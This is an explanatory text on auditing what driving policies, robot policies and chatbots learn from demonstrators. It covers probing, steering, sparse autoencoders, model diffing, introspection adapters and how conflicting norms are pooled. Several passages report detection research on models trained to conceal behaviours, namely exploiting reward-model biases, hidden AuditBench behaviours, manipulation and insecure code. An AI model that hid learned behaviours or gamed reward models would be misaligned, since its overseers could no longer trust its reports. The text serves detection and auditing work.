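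The policies did not ignore language altogether. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5 (one of the two policies) still completed the original task in 64.9 percent of trials in one set of tasks, but in only 11.7 percent in another. Whether a policy uses an input may therefore depend on the kind of situation, so an auditor can't permanently classify the input as used or ignored.

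### Changing a representation and watching the action

To find out whether the policy uses a representation, the auditor can alter that representation while the policy runs. Adding c times the probe's weight vector w to the activations h raises the probe's log-odds by c‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the log-odds of a pedestrian are −3 (a probability of about 5 percent), setting c = 6/‖w‖² raises them to +3 (about 95 percent). The camera image stays the same, but the activations now resemble those for a junction with a pedestrian.

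Suppose the auditor does this at the 200 test junctions with a clear view and nobody near, and separately moves the activations towards a blocked view. The results are again invented:

| Change to the activations | Full stops at 200 junctions |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Same distance in a random direction | 20 |
| Towards "pedestrian near" | 31 |
| Towards "view blocked" | 150 |

The policy represents pedestrians accurately, but its decision to stop depends much more on whether the view is blocked. That supports rule B (stop fully only where the view is blocked) over rule A (stop fully only when another road user is present) as a description of this policy. It also suggests that the engineers should record more pedestrians at junctions with a clear view instead of replacing the camera. The random direction is a necessary control because any large enough disturbance can change a network's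 behavior.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* reports an intervention of this kind on real policies, in near-collisions where a policy's internal prediction about another vehicle was wrong. Correcting the representation could help the policy recover its planning and even avoid the collision. This is good evidence that the policies used those predictions.

A change that has no effect is weaker evidence, because the policy may hold the same information in another layer or use a different direction from the probe's. An effect can also mislead if the change alters more than the auditor intended. For example, moving the activations towards "pedestrian near" might also move them towards "parked van". The auditor can check for this by running the blocked-view probe on the altered activations, and should keep the changes no larger than those that real pedestrians produce.

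### Features found without labels

A probe can detect only what somebody has labelled. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in a network's activations without choosing them first. A network seems to represent more things than it has separate numbers to hold them, so each number mixes parts of several. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

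x ≈ b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the direction for feature i, αᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total activity, so most αᵢ are zero in any one situation. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one thing, such as a car ahead.

Researchers still have to work out what each feature means. Ahmed and colleagues used a fixed list of concepts, some describing the present state ("bowl grasped") and others the next decision ("gripper closing next"). They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90 percent of the time the feature was active, and kept the name only if this still held in attempts they had set aside. They then tested whether the decision features influenced the policy's actions by fixing one at a high value while the robot ran in simulation.

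In OpenVLA, an open robot policy, fixing a named feature had the expected effect for 12 of 14 movements. Movement in the named direction rose from at most 25 percent of steps to at least 92 percent, while random features had little effect. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Fixing the feature named for movement in the positive x direction cut such movement from 36 to 6 percent of steps, compared with 48 percent for random features. Every direction that predicted a decision had this reversed effect in π0.5, including the directions of ordinary probes, so the reversal was not caused by misnamed features. If strengthening a "pedestrian near" feature makes a driving policy stop less often, an auditor should therefore not assume that the policy has learned to keep driving when it detects people.

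For the stop sign, the auditor would look for features such as "pedestrian near" and "about to stop". If "about to stop" is active when the car rolls over the line, poor braking is a better explanation than a learned custom. Such diagnoses are not very reliable yet. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model explain each failure from the record of active features. It identified the right type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, partly because the list of concepts did not cover every stage of the task.

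Researchers also disagree about how general these features are. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study of robot policies in which at most one feature in ten was general and most were active only in a narrow set of scenes. They attribute this to the study's method of averaging all of a frame's activations before looking for features. If many features are specific to single scenes, an auditor could label a feature "pedestrians" when it represents only one familiar junction, so testing these labels at new junctions is important.

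In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two driving models. One of them, GTRS, gives each path it might take separate scores for criteria such as progress, collisions and compliance with traffic lights. To measure a feature's influence on a score, they replaced the feature's value with its average and recorded how much the score changed. Features for a car ahead influenced every score, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model learned a correlation, since a car close in front often means there is a junction or a red light.

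That is a plausible false trigger, much like a policy that stops for blocked views instead of people. The measurement shows that the feature affects the score, but not that the car would run a red light on an empty road. It also used the ten situations where each feature was most active, so its influence may be smaller in ordinary traffic. An auditor could follow up with matched pairs of scenes showing a red light with and without a car in front.

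### Comparing activations before and after training

Even a complete list of a learner's features would not show which ones came from the demonstrators. Model diffing addresses this more directly by comparing the model before and after training. Comparing only the two models' answers can miss a tendency that seldom affects what they write, so researchers have also developed methods that use activations or next-token scores.

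Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the simplest of these, the Activation Difference Lens. They ran a language model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averaged over the samples:

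δ = mean(activations after training − activations before)

They interpreted δ in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. Second, they added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered 20 everyday prompts. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning from number sequences. When they added δ, this model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about cat coffee.

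The researchers tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give dangerous advice, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one was the cat lover. GPT-5, acting as an investigator agent, received the method's results and could send the models five more prompts. It identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. Without the results, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. It recovered details less often, giving a fairly specific description for 30 percent of the models with the results and 1 percent without them.

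#### One dictionary for two models

Averaging can mix several changes together. A crosscoder separates them by learning one list of features for both models. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that each feature has two directions, one for reconstructing the starting model's activations and one for the fine-tuned model's. If the two directions have about the same length, both models use the feature. If the fine-tuned model's is much longer, fine-tuning probably created or strengthened the feature.

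Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a small change that rarely matters contributes little to that. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term that rewards reconstructing the difference Δ between the two models' activations:

‖Δ − (W₂ − W₁)z‖²

W₁ and W₂ contain the features' directions for the starting and fine-tuned models, and z lists how active each feature is. Only features outside a reserved shared group can contribute to this term, so the shared features can't account for the difference between the models. The researchers also trained the crosscoder on responses from both models to make their differences more prominent.

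They tried this on ten fine-tuned models of kinds that Minder and colleagues had used. For each, they took the three features that seemed most specific to the fine-tuned model, read the text that activated them most, and strengthened or weakened them to see what changed. In every model, they found at least one feature that affected the trained behaviour, while earlier crosscoders succeeded on four to six of the ten. One model had learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Its starting model rejected the claim, but endorsed it once the researchers strengthened the relevant feature.

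The crosscoder also revealed a change that the training data gave no reason to expect. In the models trained on dangerous advice, one feature promoted bad advice and a second controlled refusals. Strengthening the second made a model refuse even harmless requests. An auditor who checked only for bad advice would have missed the refusal feature.

To test for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model. Every feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally. This test is easy to pass because identical models have no differences to find. An auditor would learn more by comparing two models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations in a different order. Any feature that differs between those two models comes from chance variation in training rather than from what the demonstrators taught.

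#### Differences in next-token scores

*Diff Mining* uses even less information, only the scores that the models convert into next-token probabilities. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on ordinary text and calculate, for each token v after each passage x,

difference = score after training(v, x) − score before training(v, x)

At each position, they list the tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token appears across the lists. They recommend using about 1,000 text samples, with 30 positions per sample and the top 100 tokens per position.

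The scores can reveal changes that are almost invisible in the model's answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "sorry" at some point in a text from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. An auditor who reads a few hundred continuations will probably not see it there. But if the other scores stay the same, the word's score has risen by log 10, or about 2.3, which could well put it among the top 100.

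Kocher and colleagues also tested the method on a model with 52 planted biases that it had been further trained to hide. Reward models score responses during training, and the biases were beliefs about what they score highly. For example, the model had learned that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. One pass over ordinary text produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Several of the highest-ranked tokens were versions of "AI", which pointed to the biases' common theme.

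The researchers used the list of 52 biases to match tokens to biases. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and have to guess whether the model praises it, avoids it or adds it to recipes. Other matches are even looser, such as "math" for a habit of reassuring users that maths can be hard. An auditor can use the tokens to decide where to look, but then has to state a candidate rule and test it.

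The choice of text also affects which biases an auditor can detect. One bias concerned colour words in Spanish responses, and colour tokens appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot apologises when it declines requests should likewise compare the models on refusals, because ordinary web text contains few of them.

The method detects the form of training documents as well as their subject matter. Kocher and colleagues took a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, and grouped tokens whose scores tended to rise together. One group concerned baking and another programming. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents. Nobody had set out to teach the model to use capital letters, so this may be the paper's most encouraging result for an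 auditor of unstated conventions.

### Norms spread thinly through varied data

Most of these test models learned from data about a single subject, which may make them unusually easy to diagnose. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, suggesting that when every training example shares a theme, a model can reduce its loss by always representing that theme, even when processing unrelated text. To test this, they removed δ's contribution from the activations of three fine-tuned models. All three became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

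Mixing in other data weakens the traces. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text with 40,000 training documents containing false facts. As little as one ordinary text for every ten documents made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the investigator agent no longer reliably identified even the general subject. In one of the three models they tested, the extra text also made the model learn the false facts much less well, which may explain part of the weakening there. Training a model to be a general chatbot left little or no detectable trace.

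*Diff Mining* beat the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, up to two ordinary texts for each training document. But even at that ratio, a third of the data concerned the planted subject. Suppose a chatbot learns from 100,000 example responses, including 300 refusals, and 280 of those refusals contain an apology. That pattern appears in 0.28 percent of the data, which makes it more than a hundred times rarer than the planted subject. None of these experiments shows that the methods would find a pattern that rare.

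The results for general chatbots suggest that a habit running through nearly every demonstration, such as a cautious tone, is no easier to find, even though the model could represent it all the time, like a theme. Those chatbots' training examples surely share some habits of style. Many norms also lack a distinctive vocabulary. For example, a chatbot that agrees too readily with senior colleagues may use much the same words as one that doesn't.

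Little published work applies these before-and-after methods to robot or driving policies. The nearest example is Jiang and colleagues' comparison of π0.5 before and after fine-tuning on robot demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, the activations were similar for instructions that named the same object, but afterwards the middle-layer activations were similar for instructions given in the same scene instead. This fits the robot's tendency to pick up whatever object the demonstrators had picked up in that scene, although Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the shift caused this behavior.

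A driving policy trained from scratch starts as a random network, which gives the auditor no useful behaviour to compare it with. The auditor could instead compare two policies trained on different versions of the recordings, such as one with the original passenger footage and one with that footage shuffled. Both policies should start from the same random weights, because networks that start from different weights may arrange their activations quite differently.

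### Asking the learner

An auditor can ask a chatbot what it has learned, but not a policy that outputs only steering and braking. Some language models can describe habits that nobody described to them. Betley and colleagues showed this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by fine-tuning models on examples that demonstrated a behaviour without naming it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

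One model learned from examples to prefer risky gambles to smaller but certain rewards, and another learned to write insecure code. The remaining models learned to manipulate a person into saying a particular word without revealing the aim. The researchers then asked each model about its own behaviour, for example whether it wrote secure or insecure code. The gambling model's answers were correct every time. The coding model's were correct 82 to 85 percent of the time, depending on how much of the network the researchers had trained, and the word-game models' were correct 56 to 72 percent of the time.

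These questions revealed a lot about the trained behaviour. In one, the model was told that it had been trained to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries, and was asked which way. An auditor who doesn't know that the behaviour concerns lotteries can't ask that question.

A model may give these accurate answers without anything like self-observation. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of them by adding a single direction to the starting model's activations. Perhaps a direction that represents risk makes a model choose the risky gamble and also answer "risk" when asked about itself. The answer would still be useful to an auditor as evidence of an association with risk, but the auditor would then have to test that association in the model's actual choices.

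Some evidence suggests that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same records of that behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

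#### Introspection adapters

Models' self-reports are unreliable without training, and some models have learned to conceal their behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore train models to report what they have learned. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour. One copy adds mistakes when asked to fix spelling, another always picks the cheapest home, and another plays down fire risks.

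They then train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that can attach to any of the copies. The copy's own weights stay fixed. For a copy with behaviour Δᵢ and an adapter A, training minimises

−log p(correct description | question, Llama + Δᵢ + A)

averaged over all the copies. Because the same adapter has to work on every copy, it can't simply memorise one description. In a second stage, a judge scores the adapter's reports on copies held back from the first stage, and further training favours accurate reports over inaccurate ones.

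The main test used the 56 models in AuditBench, each with a hidden behaviour it has learned not to admit. An investigator agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time, more often than with any other tool in the comparison. The agent had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success. The adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but a single correct answer among many wrong ones may not help an auditor who can't tell which it is.

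Shenoy and colleagues also used the model with 52 planted biases. Its answers to 100 general questions described 16 of the biases with the adapter and 2 without it. The model had not been trained directly on one of the 16, but had generalised to it from the others. However, none of the answers mentioned that the model had learned to exploit the preferences of reward models, which is what connected the biases. *Diff Mining* provided a hint of this by ranking "AI" so highly. A driver could similarly list a dozen habits at junctions without mentioning that they all come from being in a hurry. An auditor given such a list should look for a common explanation and test it in a situation that none of the items covers.

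The adapter works much better on behaviours that resemble its training examples. With a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and seven kinds of training behaviour, it correctly described 64.4 percent of new behaviours of the same kinds, but about 10 percent of those in AuditBench. The reports also depend on what the training examples have in common. In an experiment without the second training stage, including many harmless behaviours among the examples lowered the rate of correct reports on AuditBench's harmful behaviours from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. Shenoy and colleagues think this made the adapter less likely to report harm. An adapter trained mostly on misconduct may have the opposite bias, so an auditor of everyday conventions should train one on examples such as forms of address, hedging and apologies.

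Llama already seems to contain much of the necessary information. Shenoy and colleagues confined an adapter to one layer of Qwen3-14B, using the simplest form they tried other than a constant shift. It achieved 68.9 percent of the full version's performance. They infer that the adapter mainly brings out information already present, and do not claim that the models introspect in the strict sense.

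#### Invented reports and older habits

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter often invents behaviours. It tends to report some behaviours from its training set even when a model has none of them. This is worst for the original model, where many of the reports are false.

An auditor can use that weakness as a baseline by attaching the adapter to the starting model and asking both versions the same questions. Suppose 12 of 100 answers from a fine-tuned chatbot mention apologising whenever it declines a request. If 11 of 100 answers from the starting model do too, the report is no evidence that fine-tuning taught the habit. If only one does, the chance of a split this lopsided would be 14/2¹³, or about 0.2 percent, assuming that the answers are independent and each mention was equally likely to come from either model. The auditor should then use matched prompts to check whether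 the chatbot does apologise, since even a consistent report may be wrong.

This comparison can't reveal habits that the starting model already had, and the adapter is also worse at reporting them. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours, one of which was giving uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The adapter described the behaviours in 22 and 26 percent of its answers when they were added after it was trained, but in 8 and 10 percent when the model used to train it already had them. The models never reported either behaviour without the adapter, so it still helped. But most of a real chatbot's conventions probably predate its fine-tuning, so the adapter's failure to mention one is little evidence that the chatbot lacks it.

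## When demonstrators follow different norms

In the invented stop-sign recordings, drivers stop fully at 10 percent of empty junctions. Perhaps every driver stops about one time in ten, or perhaps one driver in ten always stops and the others never do. In the second case, the auditor has no single norm to find. A policy cloned from the pooled recordings may follow one group's norm, switch between the groups' norms or do something that no driver does, depending largely on how the engineers train it.

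### What training does with disagreement

Suppose that in another town 60 percent of drivers stop fully at empty junctions and the other 40 percent roll through at 8 km/h. (All figures for this town are invented.) A simple way to clone them is to have the policy output one speed, v, and train it to minimise the average squared difference from the recorded speeds:

0.6 × v² + 0.4 × (v − 8)²

The slope of this expression is 1.2v + 0.8(v − 8), which is zero at v = 3.2. The car therefore crosses every line at 3.2 km/h, a speed that no driver used. An auditor who counted only full and rolling stops would see a rolling stop every time and might conclude that the policy had learned the minority's norm. Comparing the policy's speeds with the drivers' would show that it had averaged the two groups' speeds.

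In practice, networks don't always blend the demonstrators' actions. According to *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of behaviour cloning for driving, the action that minimises squared error need not match any demonstrated action, but a trained network may still settle on one of the demonstrated behaviours. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) says that squared error can pull a policy towards the more frequent actions.

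A learner that assigns a probability to each possible action can do better. If it can represent two separate behaviours, the imitation objective leads it to stop fully 60 percent of the time and roll 40 percent of the time. If it can represent only a bell curve, the same objective gives it an average speed of 3.2 km/h and a standard deviation of 3.9 km/h. About two-thirds of its speeds fall between 0 and 8 km/h, although none of the drivers' speeds do.

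Engineers can also change the objective. Behaviour cloning in effect minimises

Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

where p(a) is how often the demonstrators take action a and q(a) is how often the learner does. This penalty is infinite if the learner never takes an action that some demonstrators take, so training pushes the learner to cover everyone. Swapping p and q gives

Σ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a))

which is infinite if the learner takes an action that no demonstrator takes. A learner that had to pick a single speed would then stop fully, with a penalty of log(1/0.6), or about 0.51, because rolling at 8 km/h would cost log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. In the experiments in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), the swapped version settled on one of the demonstrators' behaviours, while the usual version produced unsafe mixtures of them. A learner flexible enough to copy the 60–40 split would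 score zero on both, so the choice matters mainly for less flexible ones.

Diffusion policies start from random noise and remove it in steps until a plausible sequence of actions remains, so different noise can lead to different behaviours. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that these policies often keep only one of the behaviours they were shown. In one task, a robot had to turn a T-shaped block through 180 degrees, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so both directions were equally common in training, and trained ten policies with different random seeds. On average, each policy pushed the block in its preferred direction 97.6 percent of the time. Eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The preferred direction varied from one policy to the next.

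When Zhang and colleagues removed the noise using an exact calculation based on the demonstrations instead of a trained network, both directions appeared about equally often. The diffusion method can therefore preserve both behaviours, but the trained network often loses one. Changing how training matched actions with noise restored much of the missing behaviour. The variation between seeds is the most worrying result for an auditor, because retraining a policy on identical recordings could change which group's norm it follows.

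Good performance doesn't show that a policy has kept both behaviours either. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, on 28 robot benchmarks. Policies trained with squared error did about as well on most of them when the network designs matched. In the block-pushing task, they also had the robot carry out the average of 64 actions proposed by a flow policy. The success rate fell only from 97 to 95 percent, which would be surprising if the proposals had included both directions.

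### A test for pooled norms

Even a policy that reproduces the mixture exactly may behave like nobody in town. Call the two groups stoppers and rollers, and suppose more realistically that stoppers stop fully at 95 percent of empty junctions and rollers at 10 percent. The overall rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61 percent. A policy without memory decides afresh at each sign, stopping with a probability of 0.61. The probability of acting the same way at five signs in a row is

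for the drivers: 0.6 × (0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵) + 0.4 × (0.10⁵ + 0.90⁵) ≈ 0.70

for the policy: 0.61⁵ + 0.39⁵ ≈ 0.09

About 70 percent of drivers behave the same way at all five stop signs, but the policy does so on only about 9 percent of its journeys. A passenger would see the car stop at one empty junction and roll through the next for no apparent reason.

A policy that sees its own history can work out which group it is imitating. After one roll, the probability that the driver is a roller is

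0.4 × 0.90 / (0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.36/0.39 ≈ 0.92

so the policy should stop at the next sign with a probability of only about 17 percent. After one stop, that figure is 89 percent. A policy that learned these probabilities would be as consistent as the drivers. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) describes a learner with the necessary parts, since it takes in a series of recent observations and represents actions as a mixture of several bell curves. The series has to reach back to the previous stop sign, though, and a few seconds of video usually won't.

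Memory can also lead a policy to repeat something it first did by accident. If the car slides over the first stop line on a wet road, the policy may treat this as evidence that it is imitating a roller and roll through the remaining signs. A chatbot's history is the conversation so far, so one blunt answer could make the next more likely to be blunt. An auditor who starts a new conversation for every prompt would miss this effect.

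To find out whether the demonstrators hold different norms, the auditor can count the drivers who acted the same way at five comparable signs, then randomly shuffle the approaches among the drivers and count again. With 200 drivers from this town, the count would be about 140 before shuffling and 19 after. The auditor should shuffle only between similar junctions, because a driver who meets only busy ones will look consistent for that reason. Choosing signs from different days also helps, since someone late for work may roll through all five that morning.

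The auditor then runs the policy on many simulated journeys past five empty junctions, clearing its memory before each one:

| Journeys with five identical actions | Overall rate of full stops | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 9% | About 61% | The policy pools the norms and decides afresh each time |
| About 70% | About 61% | The policy follows one group's norm on each journey |
| Nearly 100% | About 61% | The policy copies its previous action |
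| Nearly 100% | Near 0 or 100% | The policy has one norm, or always takes its most probable action |

The policy's action probabilities can distinguish the two explanations in the last row. A policy that always stops but assigns a full stop a probability of only 0.61 still contains information about the rollers.

### Finding the groups

If the recordings identify the drivers, the auditor can compare how often each driver comes to a full stop in similar situations. An auditor who suspects that two groups differ, such as taxi drivers and everyone else, can also clone a separate policy from each group and run both in identical scenes.

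If every driver appears at only one sign, no method can detect the groups, because a town split between drivers who stop and drivers who roll through would produce the same recordings as a town where everyone stops 61 percent of the time. Engineers who remove all identifiers to protect privacy may therefore make this part of the audit impossible. Replacing the identifiers with anonymous driver numbers would keep it possible.

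Often the auditor has several decisions from each driver but doesn't know which group each driver belongs to, or even that groups exist. A mixture model can estimate the groups and their behaviour. The fitting procedure starts with a guess at each group's size and habits, calculates the probability that each driver belongs to each group, uses those probabilities to re-estimate the sizes and habits, and repeats until the estimates barely change. With the town's true figures, a driver who stopped at three signs out of five would have about an 80 percent probability of being a stopper, and one who stopped at two would have about a 98 percent probability of being a roller.

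Multi-intent inverse reinforcement learning uses the same idea but gives each group its own reward. Fitting one reward to everybody has much the same problem as fitting one speed. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026) explains that the reward tends to become an arbitrary average of calm and aggressive driving or to favour one style.

A method that groups demonstrations can fit the data well and still group them wrongly. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, tested such a method on simulated agents whose true groups they knew. They started it either from random guesses or from an initial sorting of similar demonstrations. Both versions fitted the data about equally well, but the average grouping error was 0.13 with random starts and 0.03 with the initial sorting, where 0 is perfect. An auditor can run the method from many starting points and distrust any group that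 appears in only some of the results.

The auditor also has to decide how many groups to look for. Snoswell and colleagues first estimated that taxi journeys in Porto, Portugal, formed about three groups, while *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers the number during training. However, groups of journeys may not match groups of drivers. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a passenger may ask for the cheapest or fastest route, so one driver could appear in two groups without having changed norms.

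Another approach has the learner itself separate the behaviours. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, built on GAIL, a method in which a second network is trained to distinguish the learner's actions from the demonstrators' and the learner is trained to fool it. When the demonstrations included overtaking on both the left and the right, the GAIL car overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. The researchers think this happened because the second network evaluates each action separately, so the learner can match most of the actions without completing any one driver's manoeuvre.

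Their solution gives the policy a random code at the start of each run. Another network predicts the code from the policy's behaviour, and training rewards the policy when the prediction is correct, so the policy learns a recognisably different behaviour for each code. With two codes, the policy learned to overtake on the left with one and on the right with the other. Without any labels, the predicting network then sorted the human driver's actions by side with 81.9 percent accuracy, compared with 55.4 percent for standard clustering and 50 percent for random guessing.

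Li, Song and Ermon had to specify the number of codes and how often each would occur. If an auditor specified equal groups for the example town, the method might put some stoppers in with the rollers. The codes may also separate manoeuvres instead of people, since any driver might overtake on either side. If the recordings include driver numbers, the auditor can check whether each driver's recordings mostly receive the same code.

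Some methods assume a particular explanation for disagreement among demonstrators. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) models every demonstrator as a mixture of one shared optimal policy and one shared poor policy, with more skilled people closer to the optimal one. In the example town, this would make either the stoppers or the rollers look incompetent. Inference methods that assume everyone shares the same norms have a similar problem, because they have to treat the smaller group as rule-breakers.

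### When one group's norm looks universal

A small group can dominate the recordings. Suppose ten delivery drivers contribute 90 approaches each and stop fully at 95 percent of them because their employer monitors them. A hundred residents contribute one approach each and stop fully 10 percent of the time. The pooled rate is (855 + 10)/1,000 = 86.5 percent, so a policy that takes its most probable action will always stop. But the average of all 110 drivers' individual rates is (10 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.10)/110, or about 18 percent. The same thing happens when a few annotators write most of a chatbot's example responses.

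Engineers can give each driver equal weight by dividing the weight of each approach by the number of approaches that driver contributed. If the delivery drivers really do account for most of the traffic, this makes the data less representative of it. The auditor should report the rate with and without this weighting, and state whether the policy is meant to represent each driver equally or traffic as a whole.

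Groups that work in different situations are harder to notice. If the stoppers drive only by day and the rollers only at night, a policy can fit both by learning to roll after dark. Every night-time recording would support that rule, though no driver follows it. The test of consistency over five signs would detect two groups if it pooled day and night. But it would miss them if the auditor compared day only with day and night only with night, which seems sensible.

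Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ran into this problem with HH-RLHF, one of the preference datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the helpfulness prompts were mostly ordinary requests, while most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained on the data learned to tell from the prompt which criterion applied. To study a real conflict between the criteria, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. An auditor of the driving policy could similarly ask a few stoppers to drive at night and a few rollers to drive by day.

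### Combining people's choices

Preference data combine disagreements differently from demonstrations. The usual model gives each option a score u and predicts that people choose a over b with a probability of

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people with different hidden criteria compare every pair of options equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. This happens because each option's predicted number of wins at the best fit equals its actual number (ignoring a small adjustment that keeps the scores from becoming extreme), so an option that wins more often must have a higher score.

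Suppose labellers compare clips of a full stop, a creep over the line at 3 km/h and a roll at 8 km/h. Sixty percent rank the full stop first, then the creep, then the roll. The others rank the creep first, then the roll, then the full stop.

| | Against full stop | Against creep | Against roll | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Creep | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Roll | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

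The creep wins, although 60 percent of the labellers like the full stop best. Preference training could then make the policy creep nearly every time. The result also depends on which clips the engineers include. If they left out the roll, the full stop would beat the creep by 60 percent to 40.

Labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent falsely ranked the creep last, its average would fall to 40 percent and the roll's would rise to 50 percent, so the full stop would win with 60 percent. Recorded choices may therefore reflect a group's tactics as well as its norms.

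A Borda count also does not measure how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money. In general, no method that uses only comparisons is guaranteed to find the option with the highest average value. However, the researchers show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when the disagreement amounts to similar random noise for every option.

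One way to detect hidden criteria is to train a model that gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one, then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. In one version of this method, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for a mix of the two. In another version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. An r² of 0.53 could therefore come from mixed or unmixed data, depending on the version, so an auditor needs a comparison dataset with a single known criterion.

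### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Annotators may also seem to disagree because they answered different questions. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented rules for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. For each set of rules, they collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty people answered factual questions about each item, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers counted a violation if any forbidden feature was present. Another twenty read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it.

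The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two procedures ought to give the same answer. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference remained when the people answering the factual questions were told what the setting was, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistake could harm someone.

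The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and more often reported violations where people saw none, though the difference in accuracy was less certain for comments. On average, using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data.

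Factual questions are still the right way to measure what a learner does. But an auditor who applies the traffic code to the answers will probably overestimate how many people would call the behaviour a violation. Two teams of annotators with the same norms could also look like two communities with different norms if one team answered factual questions and the other judged violations.

### What the learner should do

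Disagreement matters most where people have to coordinate. Game theorists describe a convention as one of several possible equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only what they do themselves. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but driving in the middle is not.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019), groups of ten simulated agents learned to cross a grid without colliding. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents did well within their own group but badly in a group with the other convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich then had new agents practise among themselves, while also rewarding them for matching a few observations of the group they would join. Twenty observations were enough for the new agents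 to learn which side that group drove on. Behaviour cloning from the same 20 observations did not produce a good driver.

Following the majority is easy to check and makes the learner predictable to most of the people it meets. However, the majority in the recordings may reflect who contributed most. A real majority may also have less at stake than the minority, as with the Pell Grant. At a stop sign, the pedestrians who bear much of the risk may not be among the demonstrators.

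Conditioning on the community means following the local norm wherever the learner is. This makes the most sense for pure conventions, such as driving on the same side of the road as everyone else. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method assumes that the group already has a stable convention, so pooling observations from two groups could lead to errors. It is also often unclear which community applies. A chatbot might guess a user's community from a name or dialect and be wrong about what that person wants. A local custom can also be popular but unsafe.

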